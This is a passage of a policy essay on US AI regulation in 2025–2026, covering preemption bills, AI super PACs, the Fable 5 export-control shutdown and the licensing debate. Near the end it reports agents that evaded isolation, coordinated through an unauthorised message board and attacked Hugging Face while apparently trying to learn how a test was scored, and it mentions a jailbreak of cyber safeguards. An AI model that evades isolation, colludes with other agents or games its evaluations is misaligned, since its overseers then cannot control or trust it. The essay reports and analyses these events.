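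Libertarians who care more about federalism can reply that competition between states is a form of trial and error. If Colorado writes a bad employment law, businesses can leave and other states can learn from it. This idea works well for rules about how local employers use AI, but much less well for rules about building a frontier model, because a developer cannot easily escape the laws of a state where millions of its customers live.

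Their better argument is that a moratorium passed by a friendly majority in Congress sets a precedent for an unfriendly one, which could replace fifty moderate sets of state rules with one severe federal set. In 2024, Thierer himself feared that a federal law would simply add to the state ones. The effect of a federal law depends largely on whether it sets a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. Libertarians who support preemption want a ceiling, preferably one that permits little regulation.

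They also disagreed about what should follow preemption. R Street Institute wanted Congress to repeat its approach to the early internet, and approvingly quoted Representative Brett Guthrie's view that federal and state lawmakers should avoid "duplicative and burdensome new regulations". Ball wanted to turn the state disclosure laws into federal law. Both positions would give developers a single set of rules, but only Ball's would keep the duties that states had created because of the catastrophe argument.

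FIRE, the free-speech group, raised a different objection, warning against accepting federal limits on online speech in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Blackburn's terms had suggested such a trade, in which Republicans who wanted to protect children online would accept preemption if Congress passed a law such as the Kids Online Safety Act. That bill would make platforms responsible for protecting minors from several kinds of harm. FIRE's worry is reasonable, because a platform that fears being sued over what children read has a strong reason to remove lawful material for everyone. From FIRE's position, state AI laws that courts can strike down one at a time may be less dangerous than a single national rule about speech.

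### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different bargain in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Obernolte's office. Roll Call (2026) reported that four other members, two from each party, joined in releasing the 269-page text. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which the two sponsors wrote that an AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties".

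The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have given frontier developers federal duties much like those in the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, critical safety incident reports, whistleblower protections and a system of independent verification organisations. The table compares the attempts at preemption and shows that later ones offered more in return.

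| Proposal | How long states would be blocked | What the federal government would require of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Five years, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | No direct block, only lawsuits and threats to funding | Nothing directly; agencies would consider national standards |
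| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three years, for laws on AI development | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits |

Ball called the draft, which was close to his own plan for private auditors, imperfect but "a giant leap" from where Congress had been a few months earlier. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call reported that even three years of preemption had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

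Seven weeks later, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Separating the safety rules from the rest of the 269-page draft made them easier to understand, but it did not settle the argument over state laws or win over the president.

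Some Republicans opposed any bargain. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he did not believe Congress should pass any AI regulation, The Blaze reported. Its conservative commentator objected that even staunch libertarians accepted some rules to fill gaps in existing law. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, also disagreed. In *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), he said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." Trump saw no need for them, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September. Neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by the November elections.

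### Two networks of donors

After the moratorium failed, the investors tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, the network's purpose was to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. An opposing network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic. Both networks had separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

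| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known backers | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |
| Primary results by midsummer | 25 of its 28 candidates had won, one had lost, two were waiting | Its candidates had won every race but one |

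The figures for donors and for Bores come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the primary results come from a news story republished by Representative Lieu's office.

Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily in 2024 and which soon got friendlier legislation. But the cryptocurrency companies faced almost no opposing money, whereas the AI industry was divided. In early 2026 Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The first three candidates it backed all won Republican primaries in safe seats in Texas and North Carolina. It spent $500,000 supporting one of them, Jessica Steinmann, but she also had Trump's endorsement and might well have won without the money. Two weeks later the AI and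 cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to Fortune (2026).

A record of 25 wins out of 28 shows little about whether the money affected the results, because a super PAC can choose candidates who are already ahead. A grateful winner may still be useful to it, even if its spending changed few votes.

New York's 12th District was a better test, because Leading the Future had targeted Bores, a member of the state assembly, for sponsoring the RAISE Act. He came second in the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. Estimates of the money differ mainly because more than one group supported Bores. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) counted nearly $19 million from three AI-focused PACs, including about $15 million from Public First. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a sponsor of state regulation, but Lasher had also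 campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, quoted by Fortune (2026), he told both AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Bores said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. As a losing candidate, he had reason to say so, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also concluded that the industry's groups had made AI more visible to voters. This was a serious setback for a campaign meant to prevent regulation.

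### The midterms

The donors became more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept investigation, described AI super PACs changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By its count, the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. It also reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleged broke federal disclosure rules.

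Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." By Stan's account, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

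Other counts suggest the same conclusion but don't separate AI from other factors. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most of the super PACs' money came from cryptocurrency. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters". But most Republicans, including those who kept their seats, probably lean that way, and in a bad year for a party its members in close districts lose regardless of their views on AI.

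Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Yet most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, so the results did not clearly favour either network. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but their complaints were mostly about the cost of living and the effects on their towns. The results are strong evidence that being seen as the AI industry's candidate had become a liability, but only weak evidence that voters had accepted the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

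### Before the new Congress

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, noted that they could now investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports Senator Ed Markey's joke that Democrats would send so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. It also reports the journalist Shakeel Hashim's forecast that a bill regulating frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

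That is possible only with Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Cato based its advice on these limits. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published on 13 November, Londono (2026) acknowledged that many new members wanted heavy regulation, but argued that their bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred a light touch. He saw this as a chance for modest rules that dealt with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

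That was a notable change of emphasis for a group that had supported a moratorium with no federal rules attached, although Londono had written that spring that a light touch did not mean doing nothing. The advice depends on the veto being predictable. Trump had said he opposed new regulation, but his administration had spent the summer deciding which models companies could release. He might therefore sign a stricter bill than Cato expected, especially one that gave his officials more power.

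The largest remaining dispute was over whether federal law should override state AI laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an October response to Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's plan for frontier AI, had insisted that any federal law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute". Some people who wanted much firmer rules also preferred Congress to the states. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argued on 2 December that a technology so central to national security and foreign relations needed decisive federal action. Preemption could therefore be part of a deal, but Democrats had little reason to accept it in exchange for weak rules.

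Deadlock in Congress no longer helps the libertarian side as it did in 2023, when it left developers with no AI safety law to obey. If the new Congress deadlocks, the laws in California, New York and Illinois will stay in force, and other states can copy them.

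## 2026: federal control of model releases

While Congress argued about state laws, the Trump administration began deciding, without a new statute, which frontier models companies could offer and to whom. Its first restrictions followed both a bitter quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon and an advance in what AI could do to computer networks. People still disagree about which mattered more.

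### From the Pentagon dispute to the June order

Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department but refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The department's senior research official called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex", according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, finding "no legitimate basis to infer" that the company might become a saboteur.

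In April, while that fight continued, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Officials reacted quickly, and by 5 May the Commerce Department had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was also drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before any level of government used them.

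The administration was divided over whether to go further. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Even David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, wanted the country to start hardening its computer systems.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks objected. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409 in private. It cut the government's time to examine a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The lobbying firm BGR found few other changes. Sean Cooksey, its managing director and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks might have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

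The order's clause against licensing protected companies less than it seemed to. It applied only to the section on frontier models, and the Federal Register text preserves any authority that other laws already give to government departments. An official could therefore use an existing power to stop a release without violating the order. The order also defined the models it covered by their cyber abilities alone, so a model would not qualify because it could help design a biological virus or because it resisted its developer's control.

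### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with attacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way to get past them, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

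At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

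The two sides described the danger very differently. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

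Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

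The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how grave the flaw was. Hours of begging would be a long time during an attack, but very little time to investigate a disputed finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its broader point is still hard to answer. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, every frontier model on sale could be recalled. Officials needed some way to distinguish a minor flaw from an emergency. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with the government on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

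On 26 June Commerce allowed a limited group to use Mythos 5 again, and the group grew to about 100 organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, 18 days after imposing them. DW reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. The dispute over one jailbreak thus gave the government a continuing role in the company's later releases.

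On 26 June, while Anthropic was still under restrictions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers whom the administration had approved, as the government had requested. Altman had told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company said publicly that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios.

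### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under them, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence for particular exports, without the public consultation a new regulation needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Under the government's apparent theory, a French student in Boston who asks Fable a question would therefore be receiving an export to France.

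Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and noted that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The theory works best for the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But people who use Fable send text to Anthropic's computers and get text back, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House apparently saw a gap too, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lutnick also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter named no such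 use and applied to foreigners of every nationality.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because foreign laboratories can use it for distillation. The *Review* answers that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This is a good reading of the existing rules, although distillation may be a large enough problem to justify new ones.

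Rozenshtein suggests another route, treating particular answers as controlled technology because they help someone build a cyber weapon. That would support a rule against dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on the whole model only if the safeguards could not stop those answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could.

A Biden administration rule had put model weights on the export control list, giving the government its most direct legal route to controlling model releases. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025.

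Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the last of the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to consider them. Such a power is very useful to officials, whether or not it is lawful, because they can close a product within hours and reopen it before a judge rules.

### How voluntary was it?

In July a White House official denied that the administration approves AI releases and said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Quartz, 2026). This appears to conflict with Lutnick's announcement on 30 June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

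Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described the result as essentially a licensing regime run by a government that was "officially denying that this is the case". The denial is closer to the truth for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI restricted after a request and without a legal order. OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the models of Anthropic, its main rival, went offline, so fear of the same outcome was not its only reason to cooperate. But it made its final decision two weeks after seeing that happen.

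The government also took a larger role in choosing who got early access. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. In July the administration launched a programme called Gold Eagle, and CNBC's sources said it would also decide which partners could use new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Glasswing list and a similar OpenAI list called Daybreak would both need approval. The White House again called participation voluntary.

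Officials finished the framework for reviewing new models at the start of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September. In October Conner listed basic questions that had no public answers, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing to become "trusted partners" without clear information about the programme.

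Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, sued for the records. On 30 October the government identified 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework protects internal deliberations, which seems to fit a draft better than a finished policy. Another covers classified material. There is a sensible case for keeping the details of a hacking test secret, but it is much harder to see why a company should not know what happens if it fails the test.

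The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, was more open. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Dean Ball had proposed something close to these outside audits, but under his plan companies would have received legal protection in return and auditors would have been supervised under a statute. As with the August framework, the commitments are voluntary, but a company that breaks them can't be sure how Commerce will respond.

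### Arbitrary power

Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, had opposed Anthropic's policies for years. He wrote that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", and that many people would be tempted to say it had brought the government's action on itself. He still called the action "truly outrageous", and asked how anyone could verify the identity of every user. He said it was now clear that the vetting programme was "not voluntary at all".

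In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown of *Reason* suspected that the controls were payback for the Pentagon dispute. She asked why, if the flaw was so dangerous, Americans could keep using the model when citizens of allied countries could not. This is a fair objection to the policy but weak evidence of the motive. Export law was probably the fastest tool available, and it applies to foreigners, so officials who sincerely feared the model might have written the same letter.

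Other evidence of retaliation is more troubling. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans at the time to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls ended within three weeks, and OpenAI soon faced similar but milder treatment. Retaliation therefore doesn't explain the whole policy, though the Pentagon dispute may well have made officials quicker to assume the worst about Anthropic and less willing to believe its explanations.

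Sacks defended the controls on Anthropic as a response to one company's refusal to fix a dangerous flaw. Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country would depart from Trump's "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he objected to routine approval but not to emergency action. In practice, the emergency action made routine approval easier to introduce. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described Lutnick's controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other laboratories.

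Masnick was less forgiving of the investors. Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump in 2024 partly because they feared what Biden would do to AI, and Masnick wrote that Trump had given them "a much dumber and much worse version" of what they feared. The comparison is fair as far as the rules go, since Biden's order made companies report on large training runs but did not let an official withdraw a model from sale.

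Cato focused more on the government's conduct than on Anthropic's. Its analyst Juan Londono had wanted legal limits on how officials could punish AI companies. In a podcast, Cato asked whether politicians could ever steer a new technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest firms. In *The AI Future*, which Cato republished in February, Frazier (2026) had rejected both doom and hype and called for "rights-respecting, iterative governance". The June controls were neither rights-respecting nor iterative, since Anthropic had no hearing beforehand and nobody else could learn from a standard that officials did not disclose.

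Unlike most of the others, Ball thought the administration's security concerns were serious and legitimate. He said so in *What Should Be Done*, but also wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the people doing the licensing. He expected that officials without a standard would say no every time. They also lacked expertise. The administration had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing models, and fired him within days. Much of the center's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work.

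Ball was wrong that the answer would always be no, since GPT-5.6 got its broad launch less than two weeks after the limited one. His economic argument is stronger. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it, and an 18-day shutdown would remove 15 percent of a hypothetical 120-day period. Ball also feared what would happen if only the government and a few large companies could use the best models. Libertarians have long worried about such concentrated power, and here the worry applies to a policy that officials adopted in the name of safety.

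Critics of the process disagreed about how to fix it. Ball wrote that even hardcore libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry had come to prefer clear regulation after their experience under Biden, and he thought AI companies were learning the same lesson. Brown thought it naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules, because any power to block models would invite favouritism. Rasser answered that the existing arrangement already allowed something like capture, since one company's private, untested claim had led to the removal of another company's product from the market.

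The Atlantic Council proposed a compromise under which officials would have to publish their criteria, make a written finding of broad and continuing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and renew any emergency order after 30 days. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back in 18 days, but the written finding might have, because the company could have contested it. A libertarian can support such limits without accepting that the government should have the power to issue these orders.

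### Who brought this on?

Andreessen blamed the controls on the people who had warned of catastrophe. Sacks made a narrower charge against Amodei. He said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". If a chief executive tells officials that he has built a weapon, they will probably treat it as one. Kahn also thought Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with a different political strategy.

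Ball blamed the officials and outside allies who had played down the risk and fought modest transparency laws. He wrote that specialists had spent three years urging the government to prepare early so that it would not overreact when the danger became real. He thought the administration was responding to "the fundamental reality of AI progress", not to anyone's rhetoric.

The two accounts predict different things.

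| Evidence | What would support Andreessen | What would support Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' records from April to June | They relied on the warnings and had few test results of their own | Their own tests alarmed them, and they had no procedure to follow |
| Treatment of other developers | Equally capable models from quieter companies stayed on sale | Restrictions followed ability, whoever built the model |
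| Conduct once a clear law exists | Officials still reach for emergency powers whenever someone sounds an alarm | Officials use the legal procedure |

Government records would be the best evidence, but the government is withholding those that Protect Democracy requested. The index of those records lists a draft order dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authorities between the White House's cyber office and government lawyers. Officials were therefore discussing the government's powers before Amazon's researchers reported anything about Fable. This fits Ball's account of officials who had no ready procedure, but an index entry cannot show what worried them.

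The treatment of OpenAI supports Ball's view, though not decisively. OpenAI's model faced restrictions even though Sacks and others were blaming Anthropic for the alarm. But OpenAI has also issued warnings, and by late June officials may just have been repeating what they had done two weeks earlier.

The Pentagon dispute complicates Ball's account. A legal procedure for naming a supply-chain risk already existed, and officials still used it in a way that a judge thought baseless. Clear rules might not have restrained them in June either. The existing law did allow Anthropic to get a court to block the designation, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than Ball promises.

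A larger problem with Andreessen's account is that it treats warnings as the main cause. This assumes that officials would have stayed calm if they had learned about the models' abilities from an intelligence agency or a successful attack, when they might well have reacted worse. Amodei's warning was partly a factual report about what Mythos could do, and silence would not have changed the model's abilities. Amazon raised the alarm about Fable, and Anthropic played it down.

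A related theory is that the companies exaggerate the danger to win regulation that keeps out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that many of the leaders giving these warnings gave them before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread outside the companies, but much weaker evidence that it is correct. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it failed, since it was the first company to lose its products.

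The present evidence suggests that officials wanted to act because of what the models could do, and that they acted so clumsily largely because they had no procedure to follow. The warnings probably affected the timing. Those who had resisted every federal rule bear some responsibility for the missing procedure, but Congress also contributed a good deal by failing to agree on one.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

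In July, while the government was concentrating on model releases, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They could do this whether or not the models were on sale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

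The break-in was an accident during the developer's own test, so requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented it. It is better evidence for Ball's proposal to supervise companies, including their unreleased models, than for the system the White House was building.

The incident also gives some support to believers in trial and error. A system misbehaved on a survivable scale, outsiders investigated, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Thierer prefers this after-the-fact approach, which could work here because there was still a victim, a defendant and a court. But it depends on developers learning from their mistakes, and the early signs were not encouraging. By September, CBS News was calling a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic the fourth of its kind.

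Nothing in the July incident contradicts the title of Cato's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*. Nobody died, and agents trying to find out how a test would be scored are a long way from seizing control of a country. But the incident weakens two common reasons for agreeing with Cato, namely that AI systems never pursue ends their makers did not intend and that separate systems could not combine against the people running them. The 700 agents pursued such ends and combined against their operators, without anything resembling a human wish to survive. AI systems may therefore need better safeguards even if Cato is right. The sceptical case now depends on whether more capable systems would do the same thing with much worse results, and whether developers will have fixed the problem by then.

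In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner described two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with rogue models and the government's new power over releases. He accepted that a president might need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wanted disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. To show the danger of secrecy, he imagined an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

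For libertarians, the value of such a law depends on whether it replaces the export-control route or only adds to it. If Congress creates a careful procedure for shutting down a model but leaves Commerce free to send another letter, officials in a hurry will do that instead. A statute that made its own procedure the only one could leave the government with less power than it used in June, while opposing every bill would leave that power in place.

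### Resilience without emergency powers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists outside the tech-freedom circles, also distrusted emergency measures, but for different reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. Adoption is slow, so they expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They thought the usual idea of superintelligence was incoherent and expected people to remain mostly in control.

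If they are right, governments have time to build resilience: software that is harder to break, institutions that recover quickly, and defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Extraordinary controls would then be a mistake, because they would concentrate power in a few hands to prevent a sudden change that is not coming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accepted that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expected its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and called resilience the most neglected defence.

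Resilience differs from permissionless innovation because it requires public money and institutional reform, which leaving developers alone does not provide. It also avoids much of the dispute over how likely a catastrophe is, because better-defended hospitals are worth having even if the catastrophe argument is wrong.

Slow adoption of AI is reassuring about unemployment but much less so about hacking, where it mostly delays the defenders. A large hospital may need years to adopt a new tool that a criminal group can use on the day it appears. If an AI system escapes its developer, how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI hardly matters.

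Much of Trump's June order was about resilience. It directed agencies to strengthen their own systems, share defensive tools with rural hospitals and community banks, and coordinate the repair of software flaws. Those parts drew far less criticism than the section on frontier models. But Gold Eagle, the programme that grew from the plan to distribute repairs, soon gained influence over who could use the models that find the flaws.
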